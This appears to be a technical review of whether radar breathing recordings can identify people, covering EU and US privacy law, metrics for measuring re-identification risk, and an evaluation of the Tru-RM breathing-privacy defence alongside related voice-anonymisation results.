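The law may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU is negotiating. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that the member states had agreed their position. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) describes pseudonymisation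 as a way to make data harder to link to a person. Codes do this poorly for breathing recordings, because the waveform itself provides the link.

If the EU judged identifiability only by what the current holder of the data can do, a laboratory with no named recordings could treat files shared by a clinic as anonymous, even though a sensor company could identify the patients.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems rather than data. Its definition of biometric data, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is broader than the GDPR's because it omits the condition that the data allow or confirm unique identification. Under this wording, a processed breathing curve could count as biometric data even if it identified nobody. But according to the Commission's *Recital 14*, the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR, so it is unclear how much broader the Act's definition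 is.

Whether the stricter rules apply depends on what a system is for. Statewatch's *Annex I*, which despite its title reproduces the Act's Annex III, lists three high-risk uses of biometrics: identifying people remotely, sorting them by sensitive characteristics, and recognising emotions. Suppliers of systems for these uses will have to meet the duties for high-risk systems once those duties apply.

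Remote identification means comparing someone's biometric data with a database to find out who they are, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. A care-home radar that identifies people as they enter a room would probably qualify. Recital 15 on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives examples of the features such systems use, including gait, posture and heart rate. It doesn't mention breathing, but the words "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive. Under the European Commission's *Recital 17*, the definition applies regardless of the technology or type of biometric data used.

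The medicine dispenser that opens only for Ben would not be high-risk, because it performs verification, which the Act excludes from that category. A sleep tracker that never names anyone would not be high-risk either, even if its data were good enough to identify people. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the supplier writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so the classification depends largely on the supplier's own description.

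Islam reports that researchers have recognised emotions such as sadness and happiness from radio waves reflected off the body. The Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats them as high-risk elsewhere. But Recital 18 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. An employer may therefore use radar to detect from a lorry driver's breathing that he is tired, but not to infer that a call-centre worker is angry, even if both systems use the same kind of breathing curve.

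### Research recordings under HIPAA

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US federal law on medical privacy. It binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them. HIPAA covers a sleep clinic's recordings, but usually not the data from a sensor that Anna buys in a shop.

A clinic may share recordings without HIPAA's restrictions once it has de-identified them by one of the two methods in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*.

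Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, the clinic removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and all dates more precise than a year. Removing dates prevents much of the identification based on when patients were recorded, provided that the clinic also removes them from file names and hidden timestamps. The list includes "Biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints" and ends with any other unique identifying characteristic. The rule does not define a biometric identifier, and it is arguable whether a breathing waveform is one. A minute of breathing would match many people in a large population, but Soroka and colleagues could recognise people from a full day of it. The clinic can publish a whole night's waveform if it doesn't count as an identifier, but otherwise must remove it, which leaves nothing useful to share.

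The clinic must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the information to identify a patient. This gives clinics a reason not to test their recordings with recognition software, because a clinic that identified patients that way could no longer use this method.

Under the second method, an expert with statistical training decides that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents the reasons. The expert has to consider whether an anticipated recipient could identify someone by combining the files with other reasonably available information. The same files may therefore meet the standard when shared with a university laboratory that has no other recordings, but not when shared with a sensor company that has a million named customers. If the files are published on the internet, the expert has to treat everyone as a recipient. To judge the risk, the expert would need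 to know how well software matches breathing across different days and devices, but most published tests use a few people and often a single session.

As a third option, clinics can share a "limited data set" for research, public health or healthcare operations. It must still exclude biometric identifiers, but it may include dates, towns and postcodes, and the shorter list of excluded identifiers has no final item for other unique characteristics. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. This is probably the more realistic protection for breathing recordings, because it doesn't require the waveform to be anonymous. It relies on the recipient keeping the agreement, though, and the agreement doesn't bind anyone who steals the files.

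### Fixed lists and open definitions in US state law

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. According to the ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group that led the campaign for it, the law requires private companies to tell people in writing what biometric data they collect, why and for how long, and to get their written consent.

These duties apply only to biometric identifiers and to information based on them. The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. Breathing, heartbeat and gait are not on the list, so a company could recognise Anna by her breathing every night without her written consent under this law. The Act also excludes information captured from patients in healthcare settings. A fixed list makes companies' duties clear, but it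 doesn't protect people from identification methods that legislators didn't anticipate.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act takes the opposite approach. It took effect for most companies on March 31, 2024, according to DWT's *State General Privacy Law Tracker*. The Act protects "consumer health data", which the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010* defines as personal information that a company can reasonably link to someone and that identifies their state of health. The examples include vital signs and bodily functions, so a breathing rate linked to Anna's account is protected whatever the company does with it.

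Another example is biometric data, which the Act defines as data from the measurement of physiological, biological or behavioural characteristics that identify a person, alone or combined with other data. The definition's open-ended list of examples includes gait patterns. The law firm BCLP considers the definition "quite a bit broader" than those in other laws.

Under the Act, information linked to a persistent device number is still personal, so storing Anna's waveforms under the sensor's number does not put them outside the law. The Act also covers health information that a company infers from other data, which could include illness inferred from how someone walks. A company can call data de-identified only if it takes reasonable measures to keep the data from being linked to a person, promises publicly not to re-identify it, and binds every recipient by contract to do the same.

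The Act still leaves gaps. It exempts approved research if an ethics board finds reasonable safeguards, including against re-identification. If a sensor company goes bankrupt or merges with another, transferring its customers' recordings to the new owner does not count as a sale, provided that the new owner complies with the Act. The Act also does not cover people acting as employees, so it would not protect Washington's stone-cutters from a system like MIRO.

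California's privacy law originally defined biometric information to include characteristics that "can be used" to establish identity, and it listed sleep, health and exercise data among its examples, according to JD Supra's *Is the CCPA's definition of “biometric information” broader than the definition used by other states?* Under that wording, a sleep sensor's waveform could qualify as soon as research showed that it was distinctive enough. California later changed the test to characteristics that someone uses, or intends to use, for identification. Under the newer wording, a company can store a waveform that would identify someone without holding biometric information, as long as it has no plans to identify that person.

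## How to measure whether identity is hidden

The legal status of a breathing recording under the GDPR and HIPAA can depend on how easily someone could identify the person in it. Researchers usually measure this by running recognition software on protected recordings and counting how often it still identifies the right person. A low count can mean that the protection works, or only that the software is poor at recognising people.

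### Accuracy and chance

The simplest measure is identity recognition accuracy:

accuracy = correct answers / recordings tested

If n people each supply the same number of recordings, random guessing gives an accuracy of 1/n. An accuracy of 30% is therefore worse than guessing in a group of two, but three times as good as guessing in a group of ten. If one person supplied much of the data, the fair comparison is with always guessing that person.

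A defence should reduce identification accuracy to chance level, not to zero. Suppose software always mistakes Anna for Ben and Ben for Anna. Its accuracy is 0%, but anyone who notices the swap can identify both every time.

Small tests can't separate a good defence from a mediocre one. If chance level is p and the test has m independent recordings, the accuracy of blind guessing typically strays from p by about

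√(p(1 − p) / m)

With ten people and 100 recordings, the standard error of accuracy from guessing is 3 percentage points, so guessing would score between about 4% and 16% most of the time. A defence that reduced accuracy to 14% might have hidden everyone's identity, or it might have left a weak trace that a test with more recordings would reveal.

### Ranking the candidates

Accuracy counts only the software's first choice, but an attacker can often check several candidates by other means, such as age and sex. Rank-k accuracy allows for this:

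rank-k accuracy = recordings with the right person among the k most similar candidates / recordings tested

Guessing gives k/n. Rank-1 accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy if the right person is always among the candidates.

Mean average precision measures how well an attacker could collect all of one person's recordings. Suppose the store holds R recordings of Ben, and a search places them at positions r₁, r₂ and so on, down to the last, in its list of results. The average precision of that search is

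(1/R) × (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + R/r_R)

If Ben's three recordings rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.3) / 3, or 0.77, even though the top result is correct. The final score is the mean of the average precision over all searches.

Both measures depend on how many people are in the store. Wang and colleagues' mean average precision of 75.4% in Ottawa came from choosing between two people, where a random order would score about 50%. In *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) searched for disguised voices in 11 groups of different sizes, halving the size each time from 22,024 people down to 21.

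### Thresholds, and the strangers who score higher

Verification and open-set identification depend on a similarity threshold. A false match is a pair from different people that scores above the threshold, and a false rejection is a pair from the same person that scores below it. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold θ where the two are equal:

EER = false match rate(θ) = false rejection rate(θ)

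An EER of 0% means that the attacker identified every protected recording, and 50% means that the attacker did no better than random guessing, according to *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning* (2025). A higher EER therefore means that the defence hides identity better.

The EER describes only one threshold, and an attacker may prefer another. At an EER of 25%, a search for Ben among 1,000 strangers would accept his recording three times in four, along with about 250 of theirs. A much stricter threshold might accept only one in twenty of Ben's recordings but almost nobody else's, which would be enough to identify him if a company held recordings of hundreds of his nights. Two defences with the same EER can differ greatly at that strict threshold.

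AUC, which Ahmed's team used to measure linking, covers all thresholds at once.

To calculate it, researchers compare every same-person score with every different-person score and count how often the first is higher, with ties counting as half. It also gives the average number of strangers who look more like the target than the true match does:

expected strangers above the true match = (1 − AUC) × number of strangers

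At an AUC of 0.98, this is 0.02 times the number of strangers:

| People in the group | Strangers above the true match, on average |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 1 |
| 1,000 | about 20 |
| 100,000 | about 2,000 |

The same software could therefore nearly always narrow a person's identity down to a few candidates among a sleep clinic's patients, but would usually leave many candidates among a large company's customers.

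Individual recordings vary widely around this average, though. Suppose the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. In the group of 1,000, more than a third of recordings would then have no stranger scoring above the true match, about half would have two or fewer, and one in twenty would have more than 100. The recordings with more than 100 would account for most of the average of 20. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so a test should report both the AUC and how often the right person comes first at each group size.

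### Many weak guesses

An attacker with a whole night of data can identify someone even if most guesses are wrong. Suppose software chooses among ten people and is right for 30% of half-minute recordings. If each recording counts as one vote, the right person gets about 18 votes out of 60. If the 42 wrong votes fall at random, with equal chance, on the other nine people, each of them gets about 5, and the right person would win about 99% of the time. So a defence that cuts accuracy from 95% to 30% per half-minute may protect almost nobody over half an hour.

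The calculation assumes that each error is independent of the others, but errors during sleep come in runs. Statisticians estimate the number of independent votes that a run of related ones is worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of votes and ρ is the correlation between any two. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the 60 votes are worth fewer than five, and the right person could easily lose.

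Assuming that errors are spread evenly is also unrealistic. If 35% of Ben's half-minutes look like his brother's, the brother gets 21 votes to Ben's 18, and more data makes the wrong answer more certain.

An attacker with some labelled nights could still learn such patterns of confusion. For example, if Ben's nights always split between the two brothers and his brother's nights never do, a split identifies Ben.

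Extra recordings can make a disguised voice much easier to link to its speaker. For most speakers in a test by Dufour's team, an attacker given one disguised sentence almost never linked it to the speaker's other recordings, but an attacker given five sentences did so in all 55 attempts. A test on one minute of breathing is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a whole night's recording.

### Counting identity in bits

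Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, whatever software an attacker uses. If x is the person and y is the protected recording, it is

I = Σ p(x, y) × log₂( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

where p(x, y) is the probability of that person and that recording occurring together, and the sum covers all combinations. The answer is in bits. Picking one person out of n equally likely people takes log₂ n bits, which is 3.3 for ten people and about 10 for a thousand.

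The software that is right 30% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, reveals only 0.22 bits about identity per half-minute. Sixty independent half-minutes could supply up to 13 bits, four times the 3.3 bits needed to pick one person out of ten, which is why the vote succeeds.

If the mutual information is zero, no attacker can do better than chance with that recording. But researchers can't list the probability of every possible breathing curve, so they usually train a network to estimate the value, and a poor estimator can return a low number for data that still identify people. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) uses a more practical measure, also in bits: how much seeing a candidate's similarity rank reduces the attacker's uncertainty about who is speaking.

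### A changed waveform can still identify someone

Some measures compare the waveform before and after protection, without trying to recognise anyone. Dynamic time warping is one of these. It matches two curves point by point, stretching either of them in time where that improves the match, and adds up the remaining gaps:

D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min( D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) )

Here xᵢ and yⱼ are points on the curves x and y, and D(i, j) is the smallest total gap between the first i points of x and the first j points of y. The distance between the curves is the value of D at their last points.

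A large distance shows that the signal changed, but the person may still be recognisable. If a device doubled the height of Ben's waveform, the distance would be large, but software could still recognise him from his breathing rate and the timing of each phase, which would stay the same. A change that hides his identity could also produce a small distance. If Ben's pauses are what set him apart, lengthening each one by half a second could hide him, but it would barely affect the distance because the method stretches the flat part of the curve to fit. The distance is more useful for checking how much of a breath's shape survives for a doctor to read.

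### What the attacker knows

An attacker who trains a recogniser on ordinary recordings and runs it on protected ones may fail simply because the protected recordings differ from the training data. An informed attacker gets a copy of the defence, applies it to recordings of known people, and trains the recogniser on the result. If the defence is built into a commercial sensor, the attacker may only need to buy one to get a copy.

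The clearest measurements of the difference come from speech. The VoicePrivacy Challenge is a series of contests, begun in 2020, in which teams disguise recorded voices while keeping the words intelligible. In *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021), the organisers tested the entries against three attackers:

| Attacker | Named recordings used for comparison | Recogniser trained on |
|---|---|---|
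| Ignorant | Original | Original speech |
| Lazy-informed | Disguised | Original speech |
| Semi-informed | Disguised | Disguised speech |

The semi-informed attacker corresponds to the informed attacker described above. It is called "semi-informed" because it does not know which disguise the system picked at random for each recording.

Without any disguise, the EER was 3.29%. Several entries scored above 50% against the ignorant attacker, a result that suggests perfect privacy, but one of them, from a team in Kyoto, fell to 3.75% when the attacker disguised the named recordings too. That system had built its artificial voices from the small set of test speakers. The voices sounded nothing like the originals, but most speakers' new voices were still easy to tell apart. The best entry against the lazy-informed attacker reached 37.79%. When the organisers retrained the recogniser for six systems,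 the EER fell further for all of them.

Attempts to hide identity in breathing data could fail in the same way. If a device always stretched Ben's pauses by the same amount, he would have a new but consistent pattern. The manufacturer could link all his nights to each other, and if one night were linked to his name, it would know the rest were his too.

Even a retrained recogniser may be weak, so a high EER does not prove that identity is hidden. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) invited teams to attack seven of the voice-disguise systems from the 2024 contest. The best attacks lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points compared with the organisers' own retrained recogniser. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EER of four systems fell from above 40% to between 20% and 30%. The most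 successful team started with a recogniser trained on other speech and adapted it to the disguised voices.

These attackers trained on 104,014 recordings of 921 speakers. Radar researchers often have recordings of a few dozen people at most, so their attacks are probably much weaker than those a company with many customers could mount. A radar defence that survives a small study has passed an easier test than the speech systems did before they failed.

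Attackers may also know facts that are not in the signal. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (2026) first limited the candidates to people whose location fitted what the attacker knew, and then measured how often a rule based on the voice matched exactly one of them. This is called singling out, and it does not require a name. For a sleep clinic, the known facts would be age and sex instead of location.

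### Who the average leaves out

A defence can work well on average and still fail some people. On undisguised voices, the 2024 contest's recogniser had an EER of 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men. With one disguise system, the EER was 34% for women and 20% for men, so the system protected women much better.

Dufour's team analysed 4,949 speakers individually, using two disguise systems, three recognisers and three lengths of speech. In each of the 18 combinations, many speakers were almost always linked and many almost never, but these were not the same speakers each time. Only 5 people were among the easiest to link in all 18 combinations, while 87% were among the easiest at least once. We therefore can't assume that a defence protects the people whom one attack failed to link. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of breathing in thousands of people, so a breathing study should at least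 report the result for its worst-protected participant.

### Unlinkability of stored templates

Fingerprint and face recognition systems store a template, a compact description of a person's features, instead of the original image. Engineers can protect a template by transforming it with a secret key, so a bank and an employer that use different keys hold different templates of the same finger. The standard ISO/IEC 24745 requires protected templates to be irreversible, meaning nobody can recover the original features, and unlinkable, meaning nobody can tell that the bank's and employer's templates come from the same person.

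The standard gives no method for measuring unlinkability. *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems* (Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues, 2023) proposes one that needs only similarity scores, so it would also work for breathing recordings. The researchers protect the same people's data with more than five different keys. They then compare templates made with different keys and plot the scores of same-person pairs and different-person pairs separately. If the two curves coincide, the scores cannot be used to tell whether two templates came from the same person.

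For a score s, the likelihood ratio shows how much more often it occurs for same-person pairs:

LR(s) = p(s | same person) / p(s | different people)

The linkability of that score is then

D(s) = 2 × LR(s) × ω / (1 + LR(s) × ω) − 1

or zero if LR(s) × ω is 1 or less. The factor ω is the number of same-person pairs for every different-person pair before anyone looks at the scores. D(s) is the probability that the pair comes from one person minus the probability that it does not. If a score is nine times as common among same-person pairs and ω is 1, the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and D(s) is 0.8.

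A single figure for the whole system averages D(s) over the scores that same-person pairs produce:

D_sys = ∫ p(s | same person) × D(s) ds

D_sys runs from 0 (fully unlinkable) to 1 (fully linkable). If half of all same-person pairs had a D(s) of 0.8 and the rest had 0, D_sys would be 0.4. D(s) shows which scores would reveal that two samples come from the same person, which a single EER can't show.

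The result depends heavily on ω. If an attacker compares one template with a database of N people that includes the right one, ω is 1/(N − 1). With 1,000 people, the score that gave 0.8 gives 0, because the two templates are still more likely to come from different people. Gomez-Barrero's team recommends setting ω to 1 when the true value is unknown. This is the value for a database of two people, which is the hardest case for privacy and also the situation of a couple with a bedside radar.

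The measure can miss a loss of privacy for such a couple, because it counts a score as harmless if it suggests that two recordings come from different people. If only Anna and Ben sleep in the room, showing that a recording isn't Anna's identifies it as Ben's.

The result also depends on the attack that produces the scores. In *ISO/IEC 30136 Performance Testing of Template Protection Schemes*, a talk on the related testing standard, Gomez-Barrero (2025) warned that resisting one way of comparing templates does not mean resisting all of them, and gave an example in which badly chosen keys raised D_sys from 0.02 to 0.45. In *On Measuring Linkability of Multiple Protected Biometric Templates Using Maximal Leakage*, Shahreza, Shkel and Marcel (2024) note that earlier measures compare two templates, and propose one for attackers who hold more than two. Their measure suits breathing data better,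 since a sensor may record the same person every night for years.

ISO is revising its testing standard. The current edition, ISO (2018), gives guidance on reporting unlinkability. Gomez-Barrero, who edits the revision, says it includes the D measures. A draft, ISO (2026), was open for comment from March 1 to April 20.

### Which recordings to train on and which to test on

Researchers have to divide their recordings into one part to train the software and another to test it, and how they divide them determines what the result means.

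| How the test data differ | What they still share with the training data | What success would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random windows from one session | Seat, posture, room and clothes | Someone could reassemble the pieces of one recording |
| Another session on the same day | Room, and probably clothes | The software recognises a person who leaves and returns |
| Another day | Room and radar position | The software would recognise the person next week |
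| Another room or radar | Only the person | One company's files could match another's |
| People absent from training | Nothing | The software could link strangers' recordings |

Windows picked at random from a recording are the easiest to recognise, especially if they overlap. If 30-second windows start one second apart, neighbouring windows share 29 seconds of breathing. To avoid this overlap, the Ottawa team kept only one clip from each time a volunteer sat down or lay down.

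Kobayashi's software made far more errors on data from five days than on data from one day. Testing in a new room also affects results. When Ahmed's team tested gesture recognition in a room they had left out of training, accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% depending on the room.

How strictly to divide the data depends on the claim being tested. A manufacturer that shuffles pieces of a night's recording and deletes the names needs to know whether someone could put the night back together, which it can test with random windows from one session. To claim that recordings can't be linked across nights, it needs to test on separate nights.

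Strict divisions of the data can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Suppose that software identifies ten people with 15% accuracy on unprotected recordings from another day, and with 12% accuracy after protection. The second figure is close to chance, but the software hardly worked before protection. Researchers therefore have to report accuracy before protection, on the same people and with the same division of the data.

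They also need a third set of recordings for choosing the software's settings, because choosing the settings that do best on the test data inflates the result. The VoicePrivacy organisers provide one set of speakers for development and another for the final test.

### What the protected data are still good for

A device that outputs a flat line hides everyone's identity and is useless. Researchers who protect breathing data usually report utility as the average error in the breathing rate:

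average error = (1/m) × Σ |estimated rate − true rate|

where m is the number of measurements and both rates are in breaths per minute. The true rate should come from a separate instrument, such as a chest belt, because a comparison with the unprotected radar leaves out the radar's own errors. An average error of 0.5 could mean a small error for everyone or an error of 5 for one patient in ten. And an accurate rate isn't enough for a doctor who looks for apnoea, who needs to know how many pauses the protection hid or invented.

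The 2024 VoicePrivacy results show that hiding a speaker's identity can make a recording less useful for some purposes. The system with the highest EER, 49.5%, turned speech into text and had a synthetic voice read it out. Speech recognition software then got 3.75% of the words wrong, compared with 1.85% in the original recordings. But software identified the speaker's emotion only 30.6% of the time, compared with 71% originally and 25% for guessing among four emotions. The system would therefore work very well for someone who needed only the words but be nearly useless for studying emotion. A breathing defence that preserves only the rate would likewise be of little use to someone who needed other details of the breathing.

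Tests of whether protected data is still useful should use software adapted to that data, just as tests of attacks should use attackers adapted to it. In the 2020 contest, transcription software made more errors on disguised voices, but much of the increase disappeared after the organisers retrained the software on disguised speech. A clinic could likewise adapt its software to protected waveforms, so a test with unadapted software may overstate how much usefulness is lost.

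### What a convincing test reports

- The number of people, the amount of data from each, and the chance level
- Accuracy before and after protection, on the same people and with the same division of the data
- The result against an informed attacker who retrained a strong recogniser on protected data
- How often the right person comes first in groups of different sizes, from a household to a large customer base
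- How the risk grows as the attacker combines a minute, a night and a month of data
- Results on other days and in other rooms, and with strangers included
- The result for the worst-protected person as well as the average
- The error in breaths per minute against a separate instrument and, for clinical use, the number of pauses missed or invented

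## Hiding identity by changing the signal

Software can alter a radar recording before anyone shares it, or a device in the room can alter the signal before the radar records it. Some of the software tries to hide who a person is. The physical devices mostly hide a heart rate, or keep a radar from correctly detecting how many people are at home and where they are.

*A New Paradigm for Trusted Respiratory Monitoring Via Consumer Electronics-grade Radar Signals* (2026) describes Tru-RM, which Li, Huang and colleagues believe is the first system to hide identity in a breathing signal while still measuring breathing automatically. They designed it for homes where several health devices exchange radar data. Each device should be able to read the breathing rate without learning whose it is.

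### Taking the breath apart

Tru-RM splits the phase of the range bin that contains the chest into overlapping segments, each longer than one breath. A filter then keeps the movement between 0.1 and 0.5 hertz, which covers 6 to 30 breaths a minute. The system can freely corrupt the rest, including the heartbeat and small involuntary movements, because the breathing rate doesn't depend on it.

Next, a method called variational mode decomposition splits the filtered breath into several simpler waves, each concentrated around one frequency:

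breath = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_K

Li and colleagues call u₁ the universal component, because it carries the basic rhythm that every breath has. They treat the sum of the other waves as the personal part.

The filter divides the signal less cleanly than the names "personal part" and "leftover part" suggest, because what ends up in each part depends on how fast a person breathes. The shape of a breath lies mainly in its harmonics, the frequencies at multiples of the breathing rate. Someone who breathes 15 times a minute has harmonics at 0.5, 0.75 and 1 hertz, so the filter sends most of that person's shape to the leftover part. Someone who breathes 8 times a minute has two harmonics inside the filter's band, so their shape stays mostly in the personal part. Many babies breathe more than 30 times a minute, so the filter would remove even their basic rhythm.

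### Disturbing the identifying parts

Tru-RM adds noise to the leftover part. A secret key, a string of 128 zeros and ones in the example that Li and colleagues give, sets the noise:

noise = α × sin Γ × cos Γ

Γ is the key read as a binary number. α is proportional to the signal strength in that frequency band, so stronger bands get more noise. As printed, the formula produces a single number for each key and band, at most half of α. Li and colleagues don't explain how this number becomes a varying signal, and a recogniser could learn to ignore a fixed offset more easily than changing noise.

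The personal part lies in the same band as the breathing rate, so loud noise there would spoil the measurement. Tru-RM shifts the timing of the wave instead. It first converts the wave into a rotating arrow, whose length gives the wave's height and whose angle gives its position within the breathing cycle. (This angle belongs to the breath and is separate from the phase of the radio wave.) It then turns the arrow by γ × φ, where γ is a strength that the software learns and

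φ(t) = Σ kᵢ × (π / 2ⁱ) × g(t − iΔt)

Here kᵢ is the i-th key bit, counting from zero, and g is a smooth bump about one breath wide. Each bit that equals 1 adds a bump, and successive bumps are Δt apart. This makes the personal part run early or late by varying amounts.

### Recovering the rate

Li and colleagues trained three standard networks to read the breathing rate from the disturbed signal, but the networks' average errors were between 3.18 and 4.26 breaths per minute. They therefore built their own network, which first calculates how the signal's energy is spread over frequencies. Inside the breathing band, it strengthens or weakens each frequency by up to a factor of two to match a pattern learned in training. Outside the band, it can only weaken frequencies, by up to a factor of four. Further layers smooth the result over time, and the network then estimates the rate with an average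 error of 1.2 breaths per minute.

Any device that has the network can read the rate without the key, which serves only to disturb the signal.

A small recognition network predicts who the person is from the same disturbed signal. Training adjusts the strength of the noise and the size of the timing shift to make this network fail while keeping the measured breathing rate accurate.

### The test on 13 people

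Li and colleagues recorded 13 people aged 18 to 28 sitting still on a chair in front of a 77 GHz radar. Each person provided 30 minutes of data, in sittings of 2 to 15 minutes on different days, while a chest strap measured their true breathing rate. They used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. They also tested each disturbance alone and compared Tru-RM with two earlier privacy filters, mmFilter (2023) and MuFilter (2025).

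| Protection | Identity recognition accuracy | Average rate error (breaths per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.38% | 0.9 |
| Noise outside the breathing band | 76.24% | 0.96 |
| Timing shift of the personal part | 47.97% | 1.14 |
| Both (Tru-RM) | 32.62% | 1.2 |
| MuFilter | 27.37% | 3 or more |
| mmFilter | 27.29% | 3 or more |

The loss of accuracy is small. An error of 1.2 breaths a minute is 8% of a rate of 15, and nine out of ten errors were below 1.6. This is accurate enough to follow someone's breathing rate over a night. Li and colleagues did not test whether a doctor could still find pauses in breathing from the disturbed signal.

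Tru-RM improves privacy but does not fully hide identity. With Tru-RM, the recogniser is still about four times as accurate as random guessing, which would be right 7.7% of the time among 13 people. An attacker who combined many segments from one night would identify people more accurately.

The result held up when conditions changed. At 1.5 metres instead of half a metre, the rate error rose to 1.5 and identification accuracy fell to 27.97%. Li and colleagues give no unprotected accuracy for that distance, so the fall may come from the weaker echo alone. With deep breathing, the rate error fell to 1.08 but identification accuracy rose to 34.91%. They describe this as stronger protection, although accuracy was lower for the other two breathing styles they tested. Larger chest movements probably make both breathing rate and identity easier to measure.

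### Where identity sits in the signal

Noise outside the breathing band lowered accuracy by only 7 points, while the timing shift alone lowered it by 35. The recogniser evidently relied mostly on the breathing band, but the rest of the signal served as a backup. Once the timing shift had damaged the breathing signal, adding the noise lowered accuracy by another 15 points, compared with 7 when the breathing signal was intact.

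This seems to conflict with the results of Kobayashi and colleagues, who identified people better from the heartbeat than from breathing. But Kobayashi's software differentiated the signal twice to bring out fast movement. Li's network received the phase signal, in which breathing is much larger than the heartbeat, so it may never have learned to use the heartbeat well. An attacker with Kobayashi's method might find more identifying information outside the breathing band than the 7-point drop suggests, especially if the noise there is weak.

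The result of the comparison depends on how strong each disturbance was as well as on where the identity lay. Li and colleagues also describe the timing shift inconsistently. Their method applies it to the personal part, but in discussing this experiment they say it acts on the universal part.

The remaining 32.62% probably comes partly from the universal component, which the method leaves unchanged because it contains the breathing rate. Breathing rate is itself a clue to identity, since it was the most reproducible measure in Shea and colleagues' recordings of 41 people.

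A rough calculation shows how much breathing rate alone can reveal about identity. Suppose the usual rates of 13 people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 breaths per minute, and a person's rate in any half-minute typically differs from their usual rate by 1 breath per minute. Software that knew only the 13 usual rates and picked the person with the closest one would be right about 37% of the time, mostly because the fastest and slowest breathers stand out. If it measured the rate as imprecisely as Tru-RM's network does, it would still be right about 25% of the time.

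So a defence that reports the breathing rate accurately may be unable to reduce identification to chance level in a group this small, however well it hides everything else. Doing so might require blurring the rate too, for example by rounding it to the nearest five breaths per minute. The depth of breathing, which the universal component also carries, would be easier to hide, because rescaling every breath to the same height doesn't affect the rate.

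### Two filters built for another purpose

In the table, mmFilter and MuFilter hide identity slightly better than Tru-RM but ruin the breathing measurement. The comparison favours Tru-RM, because neither filter was designed to hide identity while preserving movements of a few millimetres, such as breathing. Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ImmCOGNITO*, describe mmFilter as a module that disturbs parts of the radar data so that software can still recognise gestures but not posture. They consider it poorly suited to hiding identity. MuFilter extends the idea to several people at once, with a separate privacy setting for each part of the space.

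The five-point difference in identification accuracy is also uncertain. A fifth of the data is 78 minutes, or 156 non-overlapping half-minute recordings. With 156 independent recordings, a measured accuracy near 30% would typically be off by about 4 points.

The filters damaged the signal so badly that the breathing rate was wrong by three breaths per minute or more, yet the recogniser still identified the right person more than a quarter of the time. It may have relied partly on features that had little to do with breathing, such as each person's distance from the radar or posture that day.

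*ImmCOGNITO* contains a more extreme case, which shows that untargeted noise can destroy the useful information before it hides who a person is. Liu and colleagues added Laplacian noise, a standard privacy technique, to the point clouds of 25 people making ten gestures. Gesture recognition accuracy fell to 12.7%, barely better than guessing, while identification accuracy fell only from 52.5% to 27.8%.

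### How strong was the recogniser?

The 32.62% measures how well one network recognised people. That network saw protected data, which makes the test harder for the defence than one against an attacker who knows nothing about it. But the network was part of the training loop, and the disturbance adapted to defeat it. Li and colleagues do not report results for a new recogniser trained on the output of the frozen defence, which is what an informed attacker would use.

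Liu and colleagues' results show how much the choice of recogniser can matter. Their system also alters radar data to hide identity, in this case point clouds of gestures. They trained a network to change each cloud so that the points stay close to their original positions, a gesture recogniser still gets the gesture right, and an identity recogniser gets the person wrong. They trained it against a lightweight network called Tesla and then tested it on others.

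| Recogniser | Identification before | Identification after | Gesture recognition before | Gesture recognition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, used in training the defence | 57.2% | 4.1% | 96.5% | 87.2% |
| Pantomime | 52.2% | 19.3% | 84.5% | 58.1% |
| PointNet++ | 84.4% | 24.9% | 97.5% | 74.1% |

These figures come from a dataset with 41 participants, where guessing would be right about 2.4% of the time. The defence looks almost perfect against the network it was trained against. But PointNet++, which was not used in training, still identified people correctly one time in four, and 53.2% of the time on the second dataset, which had 25 people. Gesture recognition accuracy also fell more on networks not used in training. The defence was trained with one pair of networks, and its effect carried over only partly to others.

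Even the 4.1% average concealed one poorly protected person, whom Tesla still recognised 40.5% of the time.

Two of Li's results suggest that the recogniser was weak. It was a plain convolutional network, which slides filters along the signal, and a plain convolutional network was also the worst at estimating breathing rate from disturbed data, with an error of 4.26. Li's team cut that error by more than two thirds with a network that partly repairs the signal first. A recogniser with the same repair stage might also improve, but they didn't try one.

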